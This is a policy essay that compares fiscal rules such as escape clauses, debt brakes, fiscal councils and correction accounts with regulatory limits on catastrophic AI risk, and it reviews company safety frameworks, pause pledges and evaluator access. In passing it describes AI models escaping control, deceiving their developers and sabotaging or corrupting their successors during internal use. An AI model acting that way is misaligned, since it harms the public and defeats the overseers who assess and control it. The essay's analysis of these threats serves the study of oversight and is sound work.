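The EU created its general escape clause in 2011 for severe economic downturns in the euro area or the EU as a whole, and first used it in 2020. In its communication on the *activation of the general escape clause of the Stability and Growth Pact* (2020), the European Commission argued that the pandemic qualified because output might fall as much as it had in 2009. Finance ministers agreed three days later. Governments could depart from their budget plans only if this did not endanger their finances in the medium term, and the Commission kept reviewing their budgets every year.

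The 2011 clause had no fixed end date and stayed in force until the end of 2023, although the EU's economy had regained its pre-pandemic size two years earlier. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1263* (2024) now sets a one-year time limit, which ministers can renew. The return to the rules went fairly well. Euro-area debt rose from about 84% of GDP in 2019 to 97% in 2020, then fell to about 87% by the end of 2023, mostly because of inflation and growth. In July 2024 ministers opened excessive deficit procedures against seven countries.

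Germany's constitution is stricter about returning to the limit. It normally limits the federal government's structural deficit, which leaves out the effects of the business cycle, to 0.35% of GDP. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, can vote to exceed the limit in a natural disaster or another emergency beyond the state's control. This takes a majority of all its members, and they must adopt a repayment plan at the same time. The Bundestag did this during the pandemic, first planning to repay the money by 2042 and later moving the repayments to 2028–2058.

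Courts can enforce these conditions. The German government tried to move €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing rights into a climate fund. In November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court annulled the transfer, partly because the government had not adequately explained how the spending would help with the emergency.

### Where the path back fails

An AI regulator could copy the trigger, the outside decision and the time limit, but not the repayment plan. Suppose a company under the 1% monthly cap described earlier gets permission to run 3% a month for a year. Its chance of causing a catastrophe in that year rises from about 11% to 31%. To return its cumulative hazard to what the cap would have allowed, the company would then have to run no risk for two years, which it couldn't do while any of its models were in use.

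The exception also loses its original purpose, which is to let a government borrow in an emergency and bear the cost in better years. Extra AI risk can't be deferred this way, because the catastrophe could happen during the emergency and prevent the better years from coming. If the catastrophe would be permanent, breaking the limit has to be justified at the time by a larger reduction in some other permanent danger.

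### What would count as an emergency?

Some emergencies could pass that test. If a lethal pandemic were spreading, or another company's model had already escaped, a stronger model might be the best defence. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), describes an exception of this kind in Anthropic's original 2023 policy. Under this exception, which is close to a fiscal escape clause, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it, and then only in consultation with governments.

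The more common argument for taking extra risk is that a rival is about to take the lead. AI Futures Project would relax its cap if China sped up, and says the United States could also accelerate again if Chinese dominance became imminent. It estimates the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods.

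The risk of model theft weakens the case for an exception. A government that borrows to buy tanks doesn't give its enemy tanks too, but AI companies can't yet protect their models from state hackers. The group therefore warns that a race could give China superhuman AI right after American companies built it. Slowing down while improving security might even leave the United States with a larger lead, in which case the extra risk would have brought no advantage.

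An exception for close rivals is also hard to confine to rare cases. The EU's escape clause went unused for nine years after its creation, but the leading AI developers nearly always have a competitor less than a year behind them, so this exception would apply from its first day.

### Companies that compare themselves with rivals

Several companies have written such exceptions into their policies. Williams and colleagues found that, of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six considered risk relative to competitors' models, explicitly or by implication: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft and Amazon mostly compared their models with tools already available. OpenAI went further and allowed itself to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

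OpenAI said it would make the change only if it rigorously confirmed the facts, judged that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announced the change, and remained more protective than the other developer.

The reasoning makes some sense for misuse. If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from one company's model, strict safeguards on a second model may prevent little. But Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if the terrorist knows about the unprotected model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both. A company also has to judge its rival's abilities and safeguards from outside, though it struggles to measure even its own.

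The reasoning mostly fails for loss of control, because each model can escape independently. If one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping, another like it roughly doubles the danger. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

### How one exception sets off another

When several companies have clauses like these, one company's decision can trigger the others' clauses. Suppose four companies each run a hazard of 0.5% a month, or 2% in total. One drops its safeguards and its hazard rises to 2%, which brings the total to 3.5%. The other three respond by relaxing theirs, but stay slightly safer than the first, at 1.9% each. The total is now 7.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the increase came from the three companies that responded to the first.

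The process is hard to reverse. If the company that first weakened its safeguards restores them, each of the others can still justify its own conduct by pointing to the remaining two. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, since every increase in risk adds to the total, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition.

The danger can grow even if no company behaves outrageously. Williams and colleagues describe a slower increase, in which each company accepts a small rise in hazard because it looks harmless in isolation. If every company raised its hazard by 10% in each of ten rounds, the total hazard would be 2.6 times as high.

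The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by adding conditions about competitors. The companies may have decided this separately, since they all face the same commercial pressure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns.

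### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's retreat from its original commitment is the best documented. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company first promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In October 2024, Anthropic allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026, it made the pause depend on competitors too.

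Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until it matches their precautions. Neither commitment applies in the most dangerous situation, a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks best.

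Anthropic's main argument is that the public cares about the total risk from all developers. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen", but wanted to prepare for it.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. The political climate had turned against regulation. Anthropic also expected to need some protections that no single company could provide, such as security against the most capable state hackers. It could have redefined the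 higher standards to be easy to meet, but thought that would defeat their purpose.

The concern about ambiguity is fair, because a company that must stop when it crosses an unclear threshold has an incentive to decide that it hasn't crossed it. The argument that a pause could raise total risk needs more support. Suppose three companies each run a 1% monthly hazard and one stops. The total falls from 3% to 2% if the others' hazards stay the same. For the pause to increase the total, the other two companies' hazards would have to rise above 1.5% each. That is possible if the company that stopped was producing most of the industry's safety research, but it is a large effect to assume.

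Critics were concerned less with the argument than with whether Anthropic had kept its promise. Anthropic staff had compared the policy to the ropes that tied Ulysses to his mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. One critic, in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like this. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member now preferred flexibility to being tied to the mast, and that an executive saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many close observers consider the commitments broken, and that some now give no weight to any lab's safety promises.

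Compared with the fiscal clauses, the AI exceptions lack most of the important parts:

| Exception | Trigger | Who decides | End date | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU general clause, since 2024 | Severe downturn across the euro area or EU | National ministers, on the Commission's advice | One year, renewable | Return to the spending path |
| German emergency clause | Disaster or emergency beyond the state's control | Majority of all Bundestag members | Set by parliament's decision | Repayment under a binding plan |
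| AI Futures Project's suggestion | China accelerates | US government | None given | Tighter cap if China regulates |
| OpenAI's 2025 clause | Rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | None given | Nothing specified |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | Close rival without strong safety measures | Anthropic | None given | Promise to delay applies again if conditions change |

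### Could a regulator keep the limit and the lead?

Gan uses a model to test whether a regulator with a rival needs an exception. The regulator promises that the three leading companies' combined hazard will never exceed a ceiling of 0.0492 a month, and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The 12 months represent the time the rival needs to catch up. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so it can take at most 30.

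Both promises can hold only if safety research is productive enough. It has to cut the final model's state hazard from 2.82 a month to the ceiling, a factor of 57, or about 5.8 halvings. At the productivity that Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's example, a month of research at the usual effort removes 8.3% of all later hazard. If the companies put all their computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole reduction 17.2 months.

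That fits within 30 months, but less productive research would take longer. The reduction no longer fits if productivity is below

17.2/30 ≈ 0.57

of the fitted value, which corresponds to a month of ordinary research removing about 4.8% of later hazard. Below that level, no policy can keep both promises.

Even 0.57 may not be enough, because the companies also need computing power to build stronger models. Gan's solution is for the companies to do only safety research for 12 months, then follow the full-speed path a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so by then it has quadrupled. The same development therefore takes 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and the rest goes to safety research.

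This plan fulfills both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At that minimum, the plan's probability of catastrophe is 8%. At the fitted value, it is 2%, compared with 75% for full-speed development. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can't tell whether any plan would work.

Under this plan, customers would receive nothing for 30 months and would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Few companies could survive this without help. A regulator who could rule out productivity below the fitted value could instead choose a plan with 7.5 months of pure safety research. Customers would then lose 4.1% of the five-year value and about half of the value in the first two years, and an 8% risk would remain at the fitted productivity.

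If research turned out to be less productive, the regulator would have to break one of the promises. At half the fitted value, a policy that slowed development just enough to stay under the ceiling would delay it by 25 months, and at a quarter, by 52 months. A smaller lead would have a similar effect. With a lead of six months instead of 12, the companies would have 24 months in all, and the minimum productivity would rise to 17.2/24, or about 0.72.

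The 8% depends on generous assumptions, the AI Futures Project's judgements and a productivity that nobody has measured. In Gan's model, the regulator can observe hazard, companies obey, computing power grows regardless of the rules, and the rival appears only as a fixed deadline. Gan also assumes that the danger from each advance doesn't depend on its speed, that all danger ends when the final AI model is complete, and that early research protects later AI models in full. If half of the knowledge from that research became useless as AI models improved, the plan would need more than the fitted productivity. The conflict between the promises is more certain than the 8%, because weaker research or a closer rival makes it worse under any of these figures.

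### Racing now and pausing later

A company might offer to race first and pause once it is safely ahead. In Gan's scenario, the hazard from racing at full speed passes the ceiling after about 13 months, and no later pause can undo that. An earlier pause followed by the usual amount of safety research also fails, because the pause would have to last 17.2 months and the deadline allows only 12.

Gan also tries assumptions that favour waiting. As models improve, safety research becomes three times as productive, and half of the early knowledge fades. He then loosens the ceiling to 0.15 a month, about three times the original. Under these assumptions, a 12-month pause keeps both promises only if it begins between months 13.5 and 15.8. The companies can't learn enough during an earlier pause to protect the final models, and by the time a later one begins, they have already broken the ceiling.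 A regulator who let companies race would have about ten weeks in which to stop them, while they were probably arguing that their rival was catching up.

### Too strict to keep, or too loose to matter

A limit that allows no exceptions may be abandoned the first time it becomes hard to keep. Germany's clause covers sudden emergencies, and the court had shown that it would enforce the conditions. So when the government wanted a lasting military build-up in March 2025, parliament amended the constitution to exempt defence spending above 1% of GDP from the debt limit. Anthropic likewise rewrote its promise to pause, and did so before the situation it feared had arisen. A regulator who refuses every exception could lose the whole limit, while allowing one at least keeps the ordinary rule in place for when the emergency ends.

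Rivalry, however, may never end. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive have all expressed support for a possible pause, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stop together on verifiable terms. Nobody has defined what would start the pause, what would end it or who would decide. Under these conditions, companies race by default and show restraint only when something triggers it.

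An exception for rivalry can have a maximum size and an end date. In 2025 the EU let governments that asked for it exceed their spending limits to fund defence, by up to 1.5% of GDP a year for four years, though tension with Russia may well last longer. An AI regulator could similarly let a company run a 2% monthly risk of catastrophe instead of 1% for six months, if an outside body confirmed the threat. That would raise the company's chance of causing a catastrophe during those months from about 6% to 11%. Since the company could never make up the excess, the regulator would have to include it in the total risk that the public accepted at the start.

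## Which fiscal devices still work for AI risk?

A finance ministry can usually deal with an overshoot after it happens, whereas an AI regulator has to prevent it. A device from public finance can prevent exposure to a risk only if it acts before a developer takes that risk, as a test before training does. A fine comes afterwards, so it can at most discourage later risks.

Fiscal systems rely heavily on correction after the fact, and their record shows how often they need it.

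### How often governments exceed their limits

Between 2004 and 2024, countries with fiscal rules exceeded their deficit limits 47% of the time and their debt limits 44% of the time, according to Alonso and colleagues. Some of these excesses were legal, because the government had suspended the rule or because the limit didn't apply until a later year. Even before the pandemic, debt was above the limit in more than half of the countries.

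Europe's record is similar. The European Commission's *Compliance Tracker*, which the secretariat of the European Fiscal Board maintains, compares each country's figures with four EU rules and ignores the legal exceptions. It counts a deficit slightly above 3% of GDP as compliant if the excess lasts only one year. Even so, EU governments complied in only slightly more than half of all cases between 1998 and 2021. Sweden and Denmark complied in two-thirds or more of their cases, while France and Italy complied in one-third or less.

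Latin America and the Caribbean did better, averaging 69% compliance according to FISLAC, an online tracker for the region. But high scores can be misleading. *Sustaining Compliance with Fiscal Rules* attributes the region's good results in 2022 largely to temporary conditions, such as unexpected inflation that raised the spending limits.

Overshoots are also large and slow to fade. Alonso and colleagues put a typical deficit overshoot at 1.9% of GDP and find that a country takes four to five years to get close to its usual position. A typical debt overshoot has not faded after ten years.

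Suppose three AI companies each had a cap of 1% a month on their risk of causing a catastrophe, and complied with it no better than governments complied with the 3% deficit limit. Exceeding a 3% limit by 1.9 points means exceeding it by about 63%, so each company would run a risk of 1.63% in 47% of months and exactly 1% in the others. After 18 months, the probability of catastrophe would be about 51%, compared with 42% if all three had stayed at the cap.

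Slow correction adds to the problem. In the estimates by Alonso and colleagues, 58% of a deficit overshoot remains a year later. If that continues until the deficit is back at the limit, one overshoot eventually adds

1.9/(1 − 0.58) ≈ 4.5% of GDP

to the debt. A developer with an annual risk limit that overshot by 63% and corrected itself equally slowly would use up one and a half years' extra allowance. The government can pay off its 4.5% over the following decades, but the developer can only hope to have enough of its budget left.

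AI companies may comply with rules more often than governments do, or less often. Either way, enforcement that produces compliance about half the time is tolerable for limits on debt but would be a poor basis for a limit on extinction risk.

### A margin that nobody can spend

One reason governments miss their limits is that they aim to meet them almost exactly. In Britain, the gap between forecast borrowing and the limit is called headroom. The IFS finds that pass–fail rules encourage governments to keep as little headroom as possible, even though the forecast is highly uncertain. Ministers usually spend the gain when the forecast improves, but when it worsens they promise tax rises or spending cuts for later years, or change the rules.

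If a forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low, a government that leaves no headroom will break its limit half the time. The EU had a related problem after 2011, when it began to tolerate deviations of up to 0.5% of GDP from two of its rules. Among countries that broke those rules, the average deviation then moved towards 0.5%, which suggests that governments treated the tolerance as an extra allowance.

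An AI company under a 1% monthly cap would have the same incentive to use all of it, because moving faster brings in revenue sooner. But forecast errors matter more for risk than for borrowing. Suppose that when assessors report a hazard of 1%, the true figure is equally likely to be 0.3%, 1% or 5%. The expected hazard is then

(0.3% + 1% + 5%)/3 = 2.1%,

more than twice the cap. The errors don't cancel out, because the true risk can be 4 points above the estimate but can't be more than 1 point below it. If whichever figure is true stays true for 18 months, the chance of catastrophe is about 27%, compared with 17% at a known 1%.

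Some of this comes from how assessors report their views. An assessor who thought all three figures equally likely could report the middle one, 1%, or the average, 2.1%. Only the average represents the risk the public runs, so the law should require assessors to report it. If they report the middle figure, and their errors grow in proportion to it, the regulator would have to set the limit at about 0.48% to keep the expected hazard at 1%. It would have to set the limit at 0.2% to keep even the highest of the three figures down to 1%.

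The IFS worries that ministers would treat a larger margin as a new target. This is less of a problem for AI. A company whose risk reaches 0.48% leaves the margin between 0.48% and 1% intact, as long as the regulator controls that margin and the company can't use it. British finance ministers, by contrast, decide for themselves how much headroom to keep.

The rules must also prevent companies from submitting only the most favorable of several risk assessments. Suppose a project's true hazard is 2%, and each independent assessment has a 20% chance of wrongly putting it below a 1% limit. A company that could commission three assessments and submit the lowest would have a 49% chance of approval. The regulator should therefore choose the assessors and count every estimate.

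The IFS proposes replacing pass–fail fiscal rules with perhaps eight to ten indicators, each rated red, amber or green. A government could then argue that one red rating was acceptable because others were green. This is reasonable for a budget, where low interest costs can make up for high debt. It works badly for catastrophic risk, because excellent protection against theft doesn't compensate for a model that deceives its developer. The IFS also concedes that its system might restrain borrowing less, and relies on the bond market as the ultimate constraint. AI has no equivalent constraint, so a pass–fail limit with a wide margin is the better choice.

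### Who can report and who can stop a project

Someone other than the developer needs to judge whether a project is within its limit. Governments give the equivalent job to fiscal councils, which mostly have to rely on persuasion. Alonso and colleagues report that only a few countries require the budget to use the council's own forecasts. In others, including Spain and the United Kingdom, the government may reject the council's forecast if it explains why.

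Persuasion may still help with AI risk. EU countries that had a fiscal council before 2011 scored about 20 percentage points higher on compliance than those that created one later. Part of that gap is probably because careful governments are more willing to set up a council. A council also has years to persuade, since a government that ignores its warning this year can correct the budget next year. Someone assessing AI risk may not get another chance if a correct warning is ignored.

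AI companies have recently given outsiders much closer access than most evaluators had before. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says that such evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

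The main benefit of placing evaluators inside the company is earlier warning. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A model in internal use could also try to corrupt its successor before any outsider had seen either model. Evaluators inside the company can look for such problems while there is still time to act.

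Embedded evaluators can't make the company act. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation may not achieve much if the findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it has an interest in wider access, but the warning is still sound. METR can publish its conclusions, though Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive findings.

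When access is voluntary, a company can also agree to less in the contract than it promised. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators the same access as an employee. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but finds that the agreements fall short of the promise.

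From 1 January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that neither California nor New York has such a requirement, and that the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards. The law also has rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

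The audit is weaker than it sounds. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor examines compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks, then reports and makes recommendations. Developers write these frameworks themselves, so a company could do well by faithfully following an undemanding one. An annual audit is also slow for AI. The 18 months of full-speed development in the AI Futures Project's example would leave time for one or two audits.

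Testing every model before release would be quicker, but the details of the rule can make it ineffective. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal to make developers submit each new model to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed CAISI would end up approving models by default.

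A regulator should reverse that default, so that no model goes ahead until its assessment is complete. Developers would fairly object that a slow agency could then delay a safe model for months. The agency would therefore need enough staff, which should be feasible with only about five frontier developers. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that at this scale, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private assessment industry.

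| Assessor | When it acts | What it can do about a dangerous project |
|---|---|---|
| Most fiscal councils | Before and after the budget | Publish an opinion |
| METR at Anthropic | During development | Publish findings, subject to some redactions |
| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | Once a year | Report on compliance and recommend changes |
| CAISI under the proposal | Before release | Test the model, but not block it |
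| US government under Amodei's proposal | Before training, internal use or release | Block it |

### Amodei's five principles

Only Amodei's proposal, in the last row, gives the state a veto. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. In November, Amodei set out five principles for a law: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

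Most of these would act in advance. A company would assess a new frontier model when it began training it and again when it began using it internally, and a government agency or licensed outsider would test it too. Evaluators with roughly an employee's access would check whether the safeguards worked as the company described. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was "unacceptable", under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* is less definite, since it says the government should be able to "block or deter" the deployment of dangerous models, and deterrence alone could mean no more than a fine.

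The word "unacceptable" sets the limit here, where a fiscal rule would use a number. Without a published figure, or at least a published method, companies can't plan for the limit and a court can't easily tell whether the government applied it fairly. Publishing a figure would force the government to defend estimates that nobody can confirm, but that problem is worth accepting because people could at least see what they disagree about.

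The speed limit doesn't require estimates of risk. A company would initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. The closest fiscal counterpart is a spending rule, which limits how fast spending may grow. Alonso and colleagues note that such rules are popular because they are simple and easy to monitor. A government controls its spending more directly than its deficit, which also depends on how the economy performs. Similarly, a company controls when its researchers start using a model, but the hazard it creates depends on facts about the model that the company may not understand.

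Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's response. The group supports the assessments, the testing, the embedded evaluators and the power to block. It likes the waiting period but finds it too short. These are its median estimates of the delay from each measure, all of them highly uncertain:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
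|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait for every model improvement | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Anthropic's trial 14-day wait, if kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic is also delaying one large training run by six weeks. Lifland estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because the company's other research continues. A regulator who judged pauses by their length would overrate this delay and underrate the 14-day wait. A waiting period also limits only one use of a model. During the 60 to 90 days, the company can still sell access to the model, and the state hazard continues to accumulate.

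Lifland's larger objection is that no American law can make the risk very small. He expects doing so to take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. Unlike Amodei, he would pause AI research now to help win an international agreement. The two also disagree about what to limit. Amodei would block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security, while the AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

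For a regulator starting today, the cap and the waiting period look like better everyday rules than the power to block a model, because an inspector can check both. Lifland accepts that blocking decisions will involve contested judgements, but would still rather the government made them than the companies. The blocking power is best kept for cases that simple rules miss, such as a model that evaluators catch sabotaging its successor.

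### Automatic stops

An automatic stop takes effect unless somebody lifts it, whereas a veto depends on an official being willing to use it against a powerful company. Alonso and colleagues find that correction mechanisms work better when the conditions are fixed in advance. A few countries, such as Angola and Brazil, have triggers that require action before the government breaks its fiscal rule.

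For AI the trigger has to come early enough to allow for delay. Suppose a company's hazard grows by 20% a month and the assessment takes two months. By the time a result arrives, the hazard is 1.2² = 1.44 times the reported figure. To stay below 1%, development has to stop when the assessment shows

1%/1.44 ≈ 0.69%.

A trigger at 1% would stop the company only at 1.44%. This overshoot is another reason for a margin, separate from any uncertainty about the estimate.

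Stops work best when they depend on something that people or software can observe, such as an overdue assessment or a failed monitor. If Anthropic's system had blocked responses whenever it received no confirmation from its bioweapon filters, the contractors' conversations described earlier could not have gone ahead unfiltered, and nobody would have needed to estimate the probability of an attack.

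### What fines, accounts and criticism can still do

Fines come after the exposure, so they help only if the prospect of paying changes what a company does. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation of SB 315 and up to $3 million for each later one, according to Carahsoft, a technology distributor. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. In the earlier example, the early release was worth $35 billion to the owners, so cancelling that gain would take nearly 12,000 fines of $3 million each.

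Larger fines would still do little to reduce excess hazard itself, because a regulator can't observe it. Fines are much better suited to duties that leave a record. If a company skips a required test, the state can fine it the following week, whether or not the model was dangerous. To deter this, the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught has to exceed what the company saves. If skipping the test saves $10 million and the regulator catches three in four companies that do it, the fine has to be more than about $13.3 million.

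Lawsuits have the same limits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that new regulation should leave companies liable for harm they carelessly cause, and that liability alone is not enough.

A correction account, such as the one Switzerland uses for its federal budget, records past overspending and makes a government compensate for it. For AI, such an account can tighten later limits while some of the risk budget remains, and a regulator could make it stricter by deducting more than the excess. If a company with the ten-year budget of 5% uses 2% in the first year, it exceeds that year's share by about 1.5 points. Deducting the excess once leaves about 3.1% for the other nine years. Deducting it twice leaves about 1.6% and lowers the ten-year total to about 3.5%. The larger deduction gives the company a reason not to overshoot and gives the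 public some protection against errors in the estimates.

Threatening to cut a company's future allowance works only if the company expects to need it. A developer that hopes to reach superhuman AI within 18 months may care very little about its limit in year five. The regulator's most useful threat against such a company is to refuse permission for its next model.

Criticism requires the least from the regulator. Alonso and colleagues say that a good fiscal council increases the damage that imprudent policies do to a government's reputation. Public assessments of AI companies could influence staff and customers who care about safety. They should work best when outsiders can check whether a company kept its promise, for example whether OpenAI gave its evaluators the access that Altman offered. But criticism loses force as broken commitments become more common. The IFS observes that when one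 government breaks a fiscal rule, the next finds it easier to do the same. Similarly, AI companies that have watched their rivals drop pledges to pause have less to fear from dropping their own.

### Developers cannot rewrite the law

The comparison has mostly been unfavorable to AI so far, but a regulator of companies has one great advantage over a fiscal council. Companies don't make the rules that bind them, whereas a state makes its own national fiscal rules and can change them. According to Alonso and colleagues, more than two-thirds of countries with fiscal rules changed at least one between 2020 and 2024, and nearly half loosened their targets.

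Outside supervision of governments is weak too. In November 2003 the European Commission proposed stronger action against Germany and France over their deficits, but the EU's finance ministers refused. They were judging their own colleagues, and each might need the same leniency one day.

Unlike a government, an AI developer can't repeal a law, though it can lobby against one. If the law requires permission to train or release a model, the state can refuse, and a court can order the company to stop. Refusing permission also does less immediate harm than suddenly cutting off a government's borrowing, which might leave it unable to pay pensions. The company loses revenue and its customers wait longer for a better product, though people can die because of the delay if the product would have been a medical advance.

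Inspection is also easier for AI. A government can't know next year's deficit, because it depends on tax receipts and the state of the economy. Before a training run begins, a regulator with access to the data centre can count the chips and find out how much computing power the company plans to use. The regulator can then limit that computing power before the exposure starts, although it isn't a measure of the hazard.

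The advantage is still mostly potential. None of the serious federal bills has become law, and a government with the power to enforce a limit may not want to use it. If ministers believe that the country must stay ahead of a rival, they may welcome an overshoot, much as a finance minister may have reason not to enforce a spending limit before an election.

### Limits between countries

Agreements between governments to limit AI face the same enforcement problem as fiscal rules for sovereign governments. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a group of countries in limiting the size of training runs and restricting dangerous research. Verification is a key part of the plan because the parties don't trust each other. Inspectors could discover a breach, but no higher authority could force a great power to stop.

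Members of a monetary union can weaken their shared limits without openly rejecting them. Alonso and colleagues report that the West African Economic and Monetary Union suspended its common fiscal rules in April 2020. The pact containing those rules then expired, and the members have not formally restored it. The Eastern Caribbean Currency Union kept its debt limit but gave its members five more years, until 2035, to reach it.

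Members of an AI agreement would have a much stronger reason to react to a breach than West African governments have when a neighbour borrows too much. Excessive borrowing does limited damage to neighbours, whereas a state that loses control of an AI system could destroy every other member. But the other members might react by racing if they thought the violator was about to gain a decisive lead. Inspections would have to reveal a violation early enough for them to respond in some other way. A limit on large training runs suits that better than a limit on hazard because it gives inspectors a physical activity to look for.

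Judged by whether they act in time, and on something that people can observe, the main fiscal devices fare as follows:

| Fiscal device | Verdict for AI risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Published limit | Transfers if changed | It needs a rule for making the estimate and a decision that depends on the result |
| Safety margin | Transfers if changed | It must be wider than in a budget, and the regulator must control it |
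| Limit on spending growth | Transfers | Waiting periods and computing caps are easy to check, though they limit speed rather than hazard |
| Independent council | Transfers if changed | The assessor needs access during development, and someone must be able to refuse permission |
| Automatic trigger | Transfers | It can stop a project before the limit if it depends on observable events |
| Annual audit | Transfers if changed | It can check procedures, but a year is too long between checks |
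| Escape clause | Transfers if changed | The total risk must include the exception from the start |
| Fine | Transfers if changed | It deters breaches that leave a record, but not excess hazard |
| Correction account | Transfers if changed | It can tighten later limits only while some of the budget remains |
| Reputational cost | Transfers if changed | It needs public findings and promises that outsiders can check |
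| Traffic-light indicators in place of a limit | Fails | Good results in one area can't offset a route to extinction in another |
| Repayment after the budget is exhausted | Fails | New hazard can't be negative |
| Market discipline | Fails for the worst disasters | Insurers and investors can't collect after extinction, so they don't charge for it |
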